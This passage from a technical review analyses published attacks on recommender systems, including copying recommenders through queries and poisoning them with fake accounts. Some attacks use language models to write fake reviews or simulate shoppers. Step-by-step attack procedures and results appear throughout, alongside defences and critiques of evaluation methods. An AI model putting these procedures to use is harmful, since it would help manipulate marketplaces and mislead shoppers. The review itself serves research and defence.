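| Amazon Books | 50,000 | not reported | 80.11% | 75.43% |
| Amazon as a whole | 50,000 | 0.014% | 73.81% | 50.21% |
| MovieLens | 5,000 | not reported | 78.96% | 82.22% |

They attribute the lower figures for the whole of Amazon and for Airbnb across the United States to the small share of the catalogue they had collected. A small share includes few of the links among an item's neighbours, so the surrogate has little evidence about where to place those neighbours. The two Amazon rows support this explanation best, because both samples contain 50,000 items and concentrating on books raised Agreement@20 from about 50% to 75%. In the Airbnb rows, the number of items grows as the share of the catalogue shrinks, so either could explain the decline.

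Factors other than coverage also matter. On NetEase Music, a Chinese streaming service, the surrogate matched 81.30% of the top five from only 0.1% of the songs. Zhang and colleagues note that the service shows similar songs only for popular tracks, whose relationships are easier to learn.

All these figures are averages over items the researchers had collected. The surrogate for all of Amazon had no position for more than 99.98% of the catalogue. A seller would have to make sure the sample included their own product and the products they wanted to associate with it, which is easier within one category. About 77% of Amazon's subcategories and 42% of eBay's contain fewer than 10,000 items.

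The test may also have measured memorization. Zhang and colleagues drew the test items from the collected data and do not describe holding any lists back from training. An attacker who saved every list would score 100% on such a test. For Manhattan, the surrogate had 640,000 numbers to fit 5,000 top-ten lists, or 50,000 entries. The 97% agreement therefore shows that the map can store Airbnb's lists, but it is weaker evidence that it can predict lists the attacker has not seen.

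Collecting the lists also takes time. The researchers made at most four requests a minute, and at that pace 50,000 item pages would take almost nine days.

### Attacks on offline datasets

For ethical reasons, Zhang and colleagues attacked only recommenders they had trained themselves on offline datasets. The table shows HR@10 for the target items on BPR. MovieLens-100K has 943 users, so the two budgets are about 9 and 47 fake accounts.

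| Attack | MovieLens-100K, 1% fake users | MovieLens-100K, 5% | Amazon Digital Music, 1% | Amazon Digital Music, 5% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 0.97% | 3.94% | 0.94% | 8.67% |
| Bandwagon | 1.48% | 13.83% | 1.30% | 20.29% |
| Zhang and colleagues | 4.53% | 29.76% | 3.97% | 44.60% |
| SGLD (white-box) | 5.86% | 35.21% | 8.67% | 47.28% |
| PGA (white-box) | 6.01% | 36.54% | 8.41% | 45.20% |

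HR@10 has an unusual meaning here. In words, their formula is

HR@K = the average, over all items, of (target items in that item's top K ÷ K)

The paper's score measures the share of places in the lists that target items occupy, whereas the usual hit ratio measures the share of users who see a target. A score of 29.76% means that targets filled about three places in ten, which could be three targets on every list or ten targets on 30% of the lists. A single target could never score above 10%, because each list has ten places. Zhang and colleagues elsewhere describe success as the fraction of users whose lists include the targets, but these scores don't measure that and are not comparable with hit ratios from other papers.

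They also do not report scores for the clean models, so readers cannot calculate the lift. The gaps between attacks on the same victim are still informative.

The attack also worked on other kinds of recommender, but often only with many fake users. On NCF with a million MovieLens ratings, it scored 30.01% with 5% fake users, compared with 3.72% for the random attack. With 1% fake users, the scores were 1.24% and 0.63%. On DCF, another neural recommender, the attack scored 0.97% with 1% fake users, slightly below the random attack's 1.01%.

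In another test, the attacker concentrated on a single category. With 100 fake accounts, the attack scored 39.65% on a category of 40 crime and documentary films and 42.89% on about 3,200 blues products. A hundred accounts equal less than 0.1% of the users in the full film dataset but almost 12% of the 858 users in that film category.

Zhang and colleagues also designed an availability attack, which is meant to disrupt everyone's recommendations. On BPR with MovieLens-100K and 5% fake users, it replaced 33% of the items in the top ten, compared with 9% for random fake activity.

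### Can the lists replace inside knowledge?

Zhang and colleagues write in their introduction that the attack outperforms white-box attacks, but in their results section they call it slightly inferior to PGA and SGLD, which are both white-box. The second description is reasonable for a generous budget of 5% fake users. At that budget, the attack closed about 70% of the gap between the bandwagon attack and PGA on MovieLens-100K and 98% on Amazon Digital Music. With 1% fake users, it closed 67% of the gap on MovieLens-100K but only 38% on Amazon Digital Music, where it scored less than half as high as PGA.

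A black-box attack that matched PGA could still be weaker than the best white-box attack. PGA and SGLD both use incomplete gradients, which Tang and colleagues argue makes them weaker than they could be. Li and colleagues also designed them for forms of matrix factorisation other than BPR. On matrix factorisation, Fang and colleagues had already beaten both with their own white-box attack.

Alternating least squares is closer to the model that PGA was built to attack. With 1% fake users, Zhang and colleagues' attack scored 2.62% against it on MovieLens-100K and 4.30% on the music data, while PGA scored 4.82% and 7.61%. Without PGA's inside knowledge of the system, their attack achieved a little over half of PGA's result on both datasets.

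The comparison with bandwagon is stronger evidence that the lists help, since the attack beat bandwagon at both budgets and on both datasets. But the two attacks also build their profiles differently, which may explain part of the gap. Running the attack with ten random pairs and the same popular filler would show how much the surrogate contributed. The two attacks also differ less in the knowledge they require than it seems. Zhang and colleagues class bandwagon as needing item information and their own attack as needing none, but their attacker has to know which items are popular and, on a ratings site, the average ratings of those items. Many sites publish both kinds of information.

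The number of queries is a bigger problem for the claim. For each offline dataset, the researchers collected 100,000 trails by rating items from accounts and recording the top 20 recommendations. They describe each trail as belonging to one fake user. If that was literally true on MovieLens-100K, the attacker used more than 100 accounts for every real user, on top of the 47 that count towards the 5% budget. Reusing accounts would reduce that number, but the attacker would still have read two million list entries from a model trained on 100,000 ratings.

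With that many lists, the attacker has a great deal of data on the victim, so the result is weak evidence of what an outsider who can collect only a few hundred could do. Zhang and colleagues measured how agreement changed as they varied the number of trails from 1,000 to 15,000, but they did not report how this number affected the attack.

It is also unclear how the simulated victims produced recommendations for so many new accounts. Zhang, Chen and colleagues point out that model extraction requires a victim that can handle histories it has never seen. BPR has no parameters for a new user until the operator retrains the model or fits that user separately. Zhang and colleagues do not say which they did, or whether the ratings used to collect the lists stayed in the training data.

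### Why high agreement does not show that poisoning would work

A good copy of a site's lists is useful for choosing items, but it does not measure how easily fake profiles could change those lists. Even in the offline experiments, closer agreement did not always go with a stronger attack. On MovieLens-100K, the surrogate reproduced 95% of the top ten from BPR and 88% of the top ten from KGCN, the knowledge-graph recommender. But with 1% fake users, the attack scored 4.53% on BPR and 11.74% on KGCN. With 5%, it scored 29.76% on BPR and 22.78% on KGCN.

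On a live site, the lists may depend partly on information that fake users cannot change. Suppose Airbnb chose similar listings mainly by location and price. A surrogate could still learn that two Manhattan flats appear together, and agree very closely with Airbnb's lists, without learning why they do. But fake clicks linking a flat to one across the city might have no effect on those lists.

Where clicks do determine the list, the attacker still doesn't know how many real clicks are behind it. Two pairs of items could look equally close on the map even if one pair shares 20 customers and the other shares 20,000. Mao and colleagues add that registration costs, bot detection and fraud detection remain obstacles even for an attack that needs few accounts. Unlike Fang and colleagues, Zhang and colleagues did not test whether a filter would catch their fake profiles.

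An operator can also make the lists less useful for training a copy. Zhang, Chen and colleagues propose training the victim alongside a "student" model that imitates its lists, as an attacker's surrogate would. The victim's loss combines its usual recommendation error with a term that favours lists from which the student learns poorly. They report that this made extracted copies much worse while keeping the victim's recommendations useful. They developed the defence for sequential recommenders, which can return a list for any history an attacker makes up.

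## Copying a sequential recommender through queries, from 2021

A sequential recommender takes a history as input, so it can return a list even for a history that no real customer has. Yue and colleagues used this to copy recommenders without any real interaction data. Their surrogate is a complete sequential model that scores every item for any history, while the surrogate in *Reverse Attack* records only which items are similar. In the main tests, the attacker knows what type of model the victim is.

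### Generating histories from the victim's lists

The attacker builds each history one item at a time:

1. Pick an item at random and submit it as a one-item history.
2. Save the list of 100 items that the victim returns.
3. Draw one item from that list and add it to the history.
4. Submit the longer history, and repeat until it holds 200 items on MovieLens-1M (a dataset of about a million film ratings) or 50 on the other two datasets.

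In the camping shop, an attacker might query the recommender with the tent and get back the stove and the lantern. The attacker might then add the lantern to the sequence and query again.

The victim is trained to predict what real users choose next, so a history that follows its suggestions should look roughly like a real one. Language models generate realistic text similarly, one word at a time. Drawing an item from the list, instead of always taking the first, keeps the histories varied. For comparison, Yue and colleagues also submitted histories of items drawn at random from the whole catalogue.

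### Training the copy to reproduce the order

The lists show the order of the items but not their scores, so the attacker trains the surrogate on the order alone. The loss for one list of k items is

1/(k − 1) × Σ max(0, s(i+1) − s(i) + λ₁) + 1/k × Σ max(0, n(i) − s(i) + λ₂)

Here s(i) is the surrogate's score for the item that the victim ranked i-th, and n(i) is the surrogate's score for an item drawn at random. The first part adds a penalty whenever an item doesn't score at least λ₁ above the next item on the list. The second part adds a penalty whenever a listed item doesn't score at least λ₂ above a random item.

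Suppose the victim lists the stove and then the lantern, and the surrogate scores them 2.0 and 1.8. The margins used for Steam, a dataset of video games, are λ₁ = 0.5 and λ₂ = 1. The stove leads the lantern by 0.2, which is 0.3 short of λ₁, so the first part of the loss is 0.3. For the second part, the attacker draws a teapot (score 1.2) to compare with the stove and a mug (0.5) to compare with the lantern. The stove's lead of 0.8 is 0.2 short of λ₂, and the lantern's lead of 1.3 exceeds it, so the average penalty is 0.1. The total loss is 0.4, and the next training step raises the stove's score and lowers those of the lantern and the teapot.

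### How closely the copies agreed

The table shows Agreement@10 after 5,000 histories, with the surrogate and victim sharing the same architecture. The first number in each cell is for random histories and the second is for histories that follow the victim's lists. Beauty is a dataset of Amazon cosmetics reviews.

| Model | MovieLens-1M | Steam | Beauty |
|---|---|---|---|
| NARM | 0.605 / 0.747 | 0.642 / 0.722 | 0.511 / 0.425 |
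| SASRec | 0.516 / 0.662 | 0.556 / 0.702 | 0.213 / 0.357 |
| BERT4Rec | 0.488 / 0.593 | 0.490 / 0.667 | 0.043 / 0.291 |

Histories built by following the lists gave a mean agreement of 0.574, compared with 0.452 for random histories. The best copy reproduced about three-quarters of the victim's top ten.

A copy can recommend well without agreeing closely with the victim. On MovieLens-1M, the NARM victim placed the film a user chose next in its top ten for 82.0% of users. The copy trained on random histories did so for 80.9% and the copy trained on list-following histories for 81.2%, although their agreement with the victim differed by 14 points. A copy's accuracy alone is therefore a poor measure of how well it reproduces the victim's choices.

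Agreement was much lower on Beauty, which has 54,542 items and an average of about nine interactions per user. To test whether sparse data was the cause, Yue and colleagues removed rare items and inactive users until every remaining user and item had a minimum number of interactions. Raising the minimum from five to eight increased SASRec's agreement from 0.651 to 0.791 and BERT4Rec's from 0.561 to 0.717. But this filtering also shrinks the catalogue, which by itself makes a top ten easier to reproduce.

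The attacker may not know the victim's architecture. Across victims, mean agreement was 0.597 for NARM surrogates, 0.548 for SASRec and 0.471 for BERT4Rec. If these averages cover every combination of victim and dataset, NARM surrogates copied the two transformers slightly better (about 0.58) than surrogates that shared the victim's architecture (about 0.55).

Wang, Su and colleagues found NARM a less safe choice in *Sim4Rec* (2025), where they reran the attack with 1,000 queries against SASRec. A SASRec surrogate reached an agreement of 0.502 on both MovieLens-1M and Steam, but a NARM surrogate reached only 0.354 and 0.187, respectively. Guessing the wrong architecture may reduce agreement much more when queries are scarce.

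### Counting lists instead of histories

Yue and colleagues count each complete history as one unit of the query budget, but the attacker reads a new list after every item. On MovieLens-1M, generating 5,000 histories of 200 items takes up to a million lists, about as many as the dataset has ratings. On Steam and Beauty, generating 5,000 histories of 50 items takes up to 250,000. At four requests a minute, the fastest pace *Reverse Attack* reports for collecting lists from live sites, a million lists would take about 174 days.

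They assume a service that accepts a history and returns a list. On an ordinary website, the attacker would have to build each history by clicking, using a new account for each one to keep the histories separate. The poisoning attack that follows uses only 60 accounts, but 5,000 extra accounts would be hard to overlook among MovieLens-1M's 6,040 real users.

An attacker could use fewer histories, since agreement rose quickly with the first ones and then levelled off. But most sites show far fewer than 100 recommendations at a time. Zhao, Jing and colleagues (2025), in *LLM4MEA*, varied the list length from 10 to 200 items and found that longer lists produced better copies. Results based on 100-item lists therefore probably overstate what an attacker could learn from the same number of ordinary web pages.

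### Poisoning with the copy

To make a fake profile, Yue and colleagues alternate target items with items that seem unlikely to lead to them. The attacker uses the surrogate's gradient to find which change to the previous item's embedding would make the target a more likely next choice, then picks one of the ten items whose embeddings point furthest from that direction. When the victim trains on these profiles, it should learn to predict the target even after unrelated items. The attacker does not simulate retraining, so this is much simpler than solving the bi-level problem.

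The attack promoted 25 items at once, using 1% as many fake users as real ones: 60 on MovieLens-1M, 3,345 on Steam and 402 on Beauty. The table shows the target items' NDCG@10 before and after the attack, averaged here over the three victim models.

| Target items | MovieLens-1M | Steam | Beauty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Most popular 20% | 0.207 → 0.256 | 0.317 → 0.341 | 0.256 → 0.422 |
| Middle 60% | 0.036 → 0.056 | 0.011 → 0.020 | 0.027 → 0.220 |
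| Least popular 20% | 0.007 → 0.022 | 0.000 → 0.004 | 0.004 → 0.119 |

Over all targets on Beauty, mean NDCG@10 rose from 0.066 to 0.240. This is probably partly because the average Beauty item has fewer than seven interactions, compared with about 300 on the other two datasets, so a few fake clicks change its record much more. On MovieLens-1M, the result depended heavily on the victim model. For popular films, NDCG@10 rose only from 0.202 to 0.205 on NARM, but from 0.217 to 0.351 on SASRec.

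In Yue and colleagues' experiments, poisoning produced larger absolute gains for the most popular items than for the least popular. The most popular items gained 0.050 on MovieLens-1M and 0.024 on Steam, while the least popular gained 0.014 and 0.004. On Beauty, only the middle 60% gained more than the most popular items. These gains do not support the paper's conclusion that poisoning helps unpopular items most, which is based on percentage increases of more than 1,000% for unpopular items and 31% for popular ones.

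The test ranked each target against only 100 random items, so an item ranked 5,000th in the Beauty catalogue would make the top ten more than half the time. The attack could therefore raise NDCG@10 considerably even if the items it promoted still ranked low in the full catalogue.

An item placed at random among the 101 would score about 0.045 on average. On Steam, the middle and least popular groups stayed below that level even after the attack, as did the least popular films on MovieLens-1M. Beauty's least popular items rose from well below it to well above it, but the test cannot show how many of them reached a list that a customer would see.

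The agreement figures don't seem to have this problem. Two unrelated rankings of the same 101 items would share about one of their top ten, a score of about 0.1. One of the copies scored only 0.043, so the researchers probably compared full lists.

### Does a better copy make better poison?

Yue and colleagues also designed fake profiles using the victim itself, which is equivalent to having a perfect copy. These profiles did about as well as those designed using the surrogate, which suggests that the method of generating profiles limits the attack more than the quality of the copy does.

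This is the most informative comparison in the paper because the copies were far from perfect. On Beauty they reproduced only 29% to 43% of the victim's top ten, so a better copy could have helped a lot. One explanation for why a perfect copy added little is that the surrogate determines only part of each fake profile. About half of the profile consists of target items, and the surrogate chooses only the items between them. An attacker could choose those items at random without querying the victim at all, but the surrogate's choices did work better than random ones, so even a rough copy was useful.

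Sim4Rec, by contrast, found that copies that agreed more closely with the victim produced more effective poison. Wang and colleagues replaced the surrogate in two existing poisoning attacks on SASRec with copies made by four extraction methods. One attack was LOKI, and the other was based on the same gradient technique that Yue and colleagues use. With LOKI, the best copy did about as well as the original surrogate, which had learned from the real training data.

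The two findings may be compatible. Wang and colleagues allowed only 1,000 queries, and their weakest SASRec copies had an agreement of 0.332 on MovieLens-1M, 0.206 on Steam and 0.036 on Beauty. Improving a copy that bad could easily help, even if improving a moderately good one does not. LOKI also uses the surrogate to estimate how each fake profile will affect the retrained model, so it benefits more from an accurate copy. Neither experiment varied the copy's quality over a wide range while keeping everything else fixed, so they don't show where the benefit stops.

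### Profile pollution depends more on the copy

Yue and colleagues separately tested profile pollution, which requires the attacker to have write access to real users' histories. They added ten items to each history on MovieLens-1M and two on the other datasets, choosing items that the surrogate's gradient favoured. On Steam, this raised the targets' mean NDCG@10 from 0.070 to 0.381, while poisoning raised it to only about 0.08 (calculated from the table above).

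The quality of the copy mattered in this attack. Against NARM, pollution designed on the copy achieved 94.8% of the effect of pollution designed on the victim on MovieLens-1M, 66.2% on Steam and 55.6% on Beauty. Agreement between the copy and the victim fell in the same order. Copy quality probably matters more for pollution than for poisoning because pollution acts on the exact model the attacker copied, while poisoning acts through retraining, which replaces the parameters the attacker tried to reproduce.

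### Better histories and better losses

Most later work on extraction tries to copy the victim more closely with the same number of histories. Wang and colleagues found that histories made by following the victim's lists contain too many popular items and often repeat items. Sim4Rec makes the attacker less likely to draw an item that has already appeared often, and halves the chance of drawing one that is already in the current history. A neural network then learns to generate similar histories, and is rewarded for those on which the surrogate and the victim disagree most, so that the attacker uses its queries where the copy is least accurate.

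With 1,000 queries, Sim4Rec raised SASRec's agreement on MovieLens-1M from 0.502 to 0.723, but NARM's only from 0.689 to 0.710. Removing the first stage, which teaches the network to produce realistic histories, lowered agreement by an average of 0.147, and removing the search for disagreements lowered it by 0.065. If a query again means a whole history, 1,000 queries still require up to 200,000 lists on MovieLens-1M.

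Zhao and colleagues use a language model to simulate the customer. It reads the start and end of the history so far, infers the customer's tastes and chooses from the recommended items. They shuffle each list first, because the language model tends to pick items near the top. They also add enough random histories to cover about 90% of the catalogue. They test only extraction, not poisoning or pollution.

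Using the language model to attack NARM on Beauty cost only $7.69 when it chose five items from each list, and about $38 when it chose one. It also gave the closest copies in seven of nine tests without real data, but on BERT4Rec, plain random histories did better on two of the three datasets.

Their rerun of the older methods reversed the original ranking. On Beauty with NARM, random histories reached an agreement of 0.626, while Yue and colleagues' method reached 0.321. Averaged over all nine tests, which used a dataset of Amazon games reviews in place of MovieLens-1M, random histories scored about 0.63 and the list-following ones about 0.56.

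Zhao and colleagues blame exposure bias. An attacker who only follows recommendations never visits items that the victim rarely recommends, and Beauty has many of those. Their own attack supports this explanation, since its agreement with NARM on Beauty fell from 0.639 to 0.400 without the added random histories. The language model's histories also differed from the older method's mainly in which items they contained. On average, they were 65% closer than the older method's to real data in how often each item appeared, but only 5% closer in which items followed one another.

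The size of the disagreement is still hard to explain. For BERT4Rec on Beauty, with 5,000 random histories, Yue and colleagues report an agreement of 0.043, while Zhao and colleagues report 0.701. The two datasets have the same numbers of users and items, so details of training or implementation probably account for much of the gap. Because two runs of the same baseline can differ this much, a gain of a few points from a new extraction method means little.

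The two-part loss gives a mistake between the 99th and 100th items the same weight as one between the first and second. Zhang and colleagues changed this in their cognitive-distribution framework of February 2026. They give each rank j a value of 0.97^(j−1), turn the values into probabilities, and train the surrogate to match those as well as the order. With their settings, the first item gets almost seven times the probability of the hundredth. Agreement for NARM rose from 0.747 to 0.757 on MovieLens-1M and from 0.381 to 0.468 on Beauty. They call their attack on user histories "poisoning", but they add items to existing histories without retraining the victim, so they test only extraction and profile pollution.

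In *Data-Free Model Extraction for Black-box Recommender Systems via Graph Convolutions*, Wang, Song and colleagues (2025) extend data-free copying to LightGCN, which does not use the order of a user's history. They generate artificial interactions and use them to train a graph-based surrogate, which is meant to overfit less to artificial data. They found that this surrogate copies other recommenders especially well, and they report a 17.4% improvement on LightGCN over methods that need real data. Their results concern extraction and do not show whether a graph-based copy makes poisoning more effective.

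### Altering the lists to mislead a copy

An operator can defend against copying by changing the lists, though this makes them somewhat less useful to customers. The simplest options are to shuffle or reverse each list, which keeps the same items but hides their order. Zhang and Chen compared both with their own defence, which trains the victim alongside a student model that simulates the attacker's surrogate.

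An ordered list has no gradient, so they write the list as a table with a row for each rank and a column for each item, and put a 1 where an item holds a rank. Multiplying this table by the student's scores puts those scores in the victim's order, and they compute the student's loss from the reordered scores. The gradient then shows, for each rank, which item would increase the student's loss most if the victim put it there. An extra penalty pushes the victim to score that item above the item currently at that rank.

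Zhang and Chen tested the defence on BERT4Rec, using Yue and colleagues' attack with 3,000 histories. They ranked test items against the whole catalogue to avoid the bias of a 100-item sample. On two MovieLens datasets, the protected victim was more accurate than one that shuffled or reversed its lists, and the attacker's copy was least accurate under the defence. On Steam, the protected victim was slightly less accurate than with shuffling or reversing, but those two methods failed to stop the attack, since the copies recommended about as well as the victim or better. Reversing also stopped working on MovieLens-1M when the attacker had 5,000 histories instead of 1,000.

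The defence takes extra training time. The best penalty strength varied from 0.001 on Steam to 1 on the larger MovieLens dataset, with no clear rule for choosing it. The defence kept working when the attacker used NARM, although the student was still a BERT4Rec model.

These tests measured how well the copy recommends, but not how well an attacker could use it to poison the victim. Yue and colleagues found that even a perfect copy barely improves the poison, so spoiling the copy may not protect the victim much. An attacker could instead alternate the target with random items, which requires no lists.

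Zhao and colleagues tried a simpler defence that replaces a random tenth of each list with other items from the catalogue. On Beauty with NARM, agreement fell from 0.639 to 0.448 for their own attack and from 0.626 to 0.356 for random histories. It stayed at 0.32 for the older list-following method, which was already low. They describe the effect on recommendations as slight. If every position is equally likely to be replaced, however, each item a customer would have wanted has a one in ten chance of disappearing, so the hit ratio should fall by about a tenth. Showing shorter lists would harm customers less, since few people look through 100 recommendations.

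## Surrogates trained on partial data or another platform's data, from 2021

An attacker who makes no queries has to learn about the victim from data, and few outsiders could collect all of it. Sites may hold back some records or add false ones to protect their users' privacy, and they limit how much a visitor can download. Several groups have therefore tested attacks that use only part of the victim's data, or mostly data from another platform.

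### Missing and false records

*Data Poisoning Attack against Recommender System Using Incomplete and Perturbed Data* (Zhang, Tian and colleagues, 2021) proposes two attacks, RAPU-G and RAPU-R, for an attacker whose copy of the victim's records is incomplete and partly false. Both use WRMF as the surrogate.

In such a copy, a 0 may mean that the user never clicked the item or that the site removed the record. RAPU-G estimates which is likelier. It gives every user and item a keeping ratio (the share of their records that the site left in) and a "decent ratio" (the share it left unaltered). For each pair of user and item, K is the average of their two keeping ratios and G the average of their two decent ratios. The method then allows for three origins of an entry:

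- With probability 1 − K, the site removed the record, so the entry is 0.
- With probability K × (1 − G), the site altered the record, and the entry follows a bell curve around the average entry in the table, m.
- With probability K × G, the entry is genuine and follows a bell curve around the surrogate's prediction, p.

An entry influences the surrogate in proportion to the probability that it is genuine. For a 0, that probability is

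K × G × N(p) ÷ [K × G × N(p) + K × (1 − G) × N(m) + (1 − K)]

where N(p) and N(m) are the heights at 0 of the bell curves around p and m. Suppose K and G are 0.8, the paper's starting values, and m is 0.06, as on MovieLens-100K. If the surrogate predicts 0.1 for a film the user has no record of watching, the 0 gets a weight of 0.66. If it predicts 0.9, the 0 gets a weight of only 0.02. The attack alternates between updating the ratios and training the surrogate. It cannot tell a deleted click from a film the user would enjoy but has never come across. That may do little harm, since the attacker mainly wants to know the user's tastes.

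RAPU-G computes the fake profiles with Tang and colleagues' bi-level method, but adds each item's popularity to its entry before turning the entries into clicks. RAPU-R avoids the bi-level problem and works backwards. The attacker calculates how the target's numbers should change to make it appeal to real users, then what numbers a fake user would need to move them that way, and then which items would give the fake user those numbers. RAPU-R considers only the most popular 10% of items, because these probably still have enough records for the surrogate to represent them accurately. RAPU-R ran more than ten times as fast as Tang and colleagues' attack.

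In the main test, the attacker's copy had 90% as many genuine records as the original, plus false records equal to another 10%. The table shows how many percentage points HR@50 rose with 1% fake users. A hit means that at least one of five target items appeared in the top 50.

| Fake profiles | MovieLens, WRMF | MovieLens, NCF | MovieLens, LightGCN | Amazon videos, WRMF | Amazon videos, NCF | Amazon videos, LightGCN |
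|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random items and some popular ones | 1.0 | 3.2 | 0.6 | 7.0 | 5.3 | 5.3 |
| Tang and colleagues | 1.8 | 5.4 | 1.0 | 8.4 | 8.0 | 13.1 |
| RAPU-R | 3.0 | 6.0 | 1.1 | 9.7 | 7.4 | 11.1 |
| RAPU-G | 2.4 | 6.2 | 1.8 | 10.1 | 11.0 | 15.8 |

RAPU-G beat Tang and colleagues' attack in all six columns, and its poison transferred from WRMF to the other two models. But its handling of missing records may not explain the whole gain, because RAPU-G also favours popular items and the researchers did not test the two changes separately. RAPU-R does not model missing records, yet it beat Tang and colleagues' attack in four columns.

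Zhang and colleagues also varied the damage to the MovieLens data. As they removed more records, RAPU-G's results on NCF and LightGCN hardly changed, while Tang and colleagues' attack weakened. When they added 20% false records, Tang and colleagues' attack on WRMF fell to about the level of simpler methods, and RAPU-G still did clearly better. Obscure films remained hard to promote. With 3% fake users on WRMF, RAPU-G raised the most popular fifth of films by 4.0 points and the least popular fifth by 0.4.

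These tests remove records at random, which makes the attack easier than most real gaps would. An attacker who collects public reviews has no data on customers who never write one, and reweighting the collected records cannot recover that data.

Mao and colleagues instead withheld whole users. Their attacker trains WRMF on half the users, and the victim trains on all of them. The attacker picks a "trigger" item that is easier to promote to a chosen group of similar users, then pairs it with the target in the fake profiles. With ten fake accounts on Amazon book data, HR@20 within the group rose from zero to 1.14% on WRMF and to 0.76% on both ItemAE and Mult-VAE. Tang and colleagues' attack never exceeded 0.10%. These gains are small, though. If the smallest non-zero score, 0.095%, is one reader in about 1,050, the best result is about 12 readers. Mao and colleagues report no run with the full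 data, so the effect of withholding half the users is unknown. They expect data from an unrelated platform to transfer less well.

### Learning the shape of another platform's data

*Practical Cross-System Shilling Attacks with Limited Access to Data* (Zeng, Li and colleagues, 2023) introduces PC-Attack, which is trained mainly on a public dataset from another platform and then adjusted with at most 10% of the victim's data. CopyAttack also used a second platform, but the two platforms had to share items. PC-Attack learns only how users and items are linked, so the platforms don't need to share any users or items.

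The attack works as follows:

1. Describe the surroundings of each user and item in the public data in two ways: as a sample of nearby links, and as a list of direct neighbours followed by the neighbours' neighbours.
2. Train a neural network for each description, so that the two networks give similar numbers for the same user or item and different numbers for different ones.
3. On the victim's site, start from a popular item, find some of its buyers and the other items they bought, and run the trained networks on this fragment. Give all other users and items random numbers.
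4. Adjust the numbers until the target is close to every other item and its real buyers are close to every other user. This imitates a recommender after a successful attack, as Huang and colleagues' surrogate did.
5. For each fake profile, draw 50 users who now seem likely to want the target and copy items their histories share. Add ten popular items and the target itself.

Besides the fragment, the attacker has to know who really interacted with the target and roughly how many users and items the site has.

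Zeng and colleagues trained the networks on Yelp and attacked seven models: WRMF, NCF, the graph-based models LightGCN and NGCF, and three autoencoders. They always used 50 fake accounts, equal to 1.7% of the number of real users in the Amazon car-products data, 6.4% in FilmTrust and 4.1% in the Amazon tools data. The table shows HR@50, averaged here over the seven models.

| Fake profiles | Car products | FilmTrust | Tools |
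|---|---|---|---|
| Random attack | 27.9% | 73.3% | 38.5% |
| PC-Attack, at most 10% of the victim's data | 36.4% | 84.5% | 27.1% |
| PC-Attack, all of the victim's data | 39.4% | 85.3% | 38.3% |

With a tenth of the data instead of all of it, PC-Attack's average hit ratio fell by three points or less on two datasets and by 11 points on the third. Individual results varied widely. On NCF with the tools data, the hit ratio fell from 77.5% to 19.9%, but PC-Attack did better with less data in 10 of the 21 tests. When Zeng and colleagues reduced the share further on FilmTrust, the attack weakened gradually.

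The PC-Attack paper calls the comparison unfair to its method because the other attacks had the complete data. That reason hardly applies to the random attack, which makes little use of the data and still won on the tools dataset. The paper gives no scores for clean models, so readers can't calculate how much each attack raised the scores. Its results for two baselines, the segmented attack and AUSH, are identical in all 21 tests, probably because of a copying error.

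The outside data's contribution is less clear, because Zeng and colleagues did not test PC-Attack without it. When they varied the source, the average hit ratio on FilmTrust stayed between 83% and 85%. On car products, it fell from 36.4% with Yelp to 26.2% with the tools data, which has about a quarter as many interactions. The lower figure is slightly below the random attack's. The choice of source can therefore matter a good deal, and a small source may not help.

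The starting item matters too. Against WRMF on FilmTrust, a randomly chosen item did almost as well as the most popular one, and popular items are the easiest for an attacker to find. An obscure item did much worse because so few links led away from it.

### What review text adds

Some recommenders also use reviews. DeepCoNN, for example, predicts whether a person will like an item based on that person's reviews and other people's reviews of the item. *Review-Incorporated Model-Agnostic Profile Injection Attacks on Recommender Systems* (Yang, Yao and colleagues, 2023) introduced R-Trojan, which gives fake accounts both ratings and reviews.

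R-Trojan starts from real profiles, giving priority to users with long histories who bought items similar to the target. A neural network turns these profiles into fake ratings, and GPT-2, an early language model that the attacker trained further on real reviews, generates review text to match the ratings. A surrogate, DeepCoNN++, estimates how well the fake profiles promote the target, and a detector classifies them as real or fake. The attacker uses both results to improve the profiles.

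With 3% fake users on Amazon's musical-instrument data, R-Trojan reached an HR@10 of 55.3% on WRMF, 33.8% on NCF and 18.6% on LightGCN. The best ratings-only attacks reached 48.0%, 27.1% and 15.1%. Yang and colleagues credit the reviews, but these three victim models don't use reviews as input, so the text could have helped only indirectly, by leading the surrogate to choose better items. R-Trojan also differs from the other attacks in its surrogate and its starting profiles, and the researchers did not test it without text.

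Yang, Li and colleagues' follow-up, RAGAN, replaces GPT-2 with Google's Gemini 1.5 Flash. In *Retrieval-Augmented Review Generation for Poisoning Recommender Systems* (2025), they show the model three real reviews for every fake one it writes. To choose these reviews, they look for products with similar pictures, keep reviews with the same star rating, and favour those closest to the product's description. They also ask the model to write in a particular style, such as a shopper who cares about price.

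The table shows HR@10 on the musical-instrument data when they removed parts of RAGAN or half of its data.

| Version of RAGAN | WRMF | NCF | LightGCN | DeepCoNN |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Complete | 63.1% | 42.1% | 25.7% | 56.2% |
| Half of the victim's data | 57.8% | 39.0% | 22.0% | 52.1% |
| No example reviews | 55.8% | 35.3% | 19.7% | 40.6% |
| No feedback from the surrogate | 46.7% | 26.1% | 14.1% | 30.2% |

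Removing half the data lowered the results by 3 to 5 points here and by only 1 to 2 on Yelp. The surrogate's feedback added more than the example reviews did on every victim model. The examples added 6 to 7 points on the three models that ignore text and almost 16 on DeepCoNN, which is consistent with the idea that models that use review text are more vulnerable to good fake reviews. On Yelp, though, the examples added only 3.3 points on DeepCoNN, compared with 6.4 on WRMF.

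Every version in the table includes reviews. Yang and colleagues tested only the reviews' quality, arguing that R-Trojan had already shown the benefit of including them. But R-Trojan had not shown this separately from its other changes. If the victim ignores text, an attacker could compute the profiles using reviews and never post the reviews, with the same effect on the recommendations.

Gu, Liu and colleagues (2025) provide a more direct test in *LLM-Based User Simulation for Low-Knowledge Shilling Attacks on Recommender Systems*. In their attack, Agent4SR, a language model simulates fake customers who choose, rate and review products. The attacker needs no interaction data or surrogate model. When the fake customers praise other products, they mention features of the target product. If the target is a large gaming screen, a review of a game controller might praise how immersive it feels.

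Gu and colleagues replaced the victim's numerical representation of these reviews with random numbers and kept the ratings. On Amazon book data, HR@10 fell from 1.12% to 0.72% on one review-reading model and from 0.63% to 0.58% on another. The attack used 172 fake accounts against 3,441 real users, so the review text put the target item in the top 10 for about 14 more users on the first model and fewer than two more on the second. Adding R-Trojan's style of reviews to rule-based attacks usually raised the hit ratio by less than 0.1 percentage points, and never by more than 0.7. These gains are far smaller than RAGAN's, though the victims and datasets also differ.

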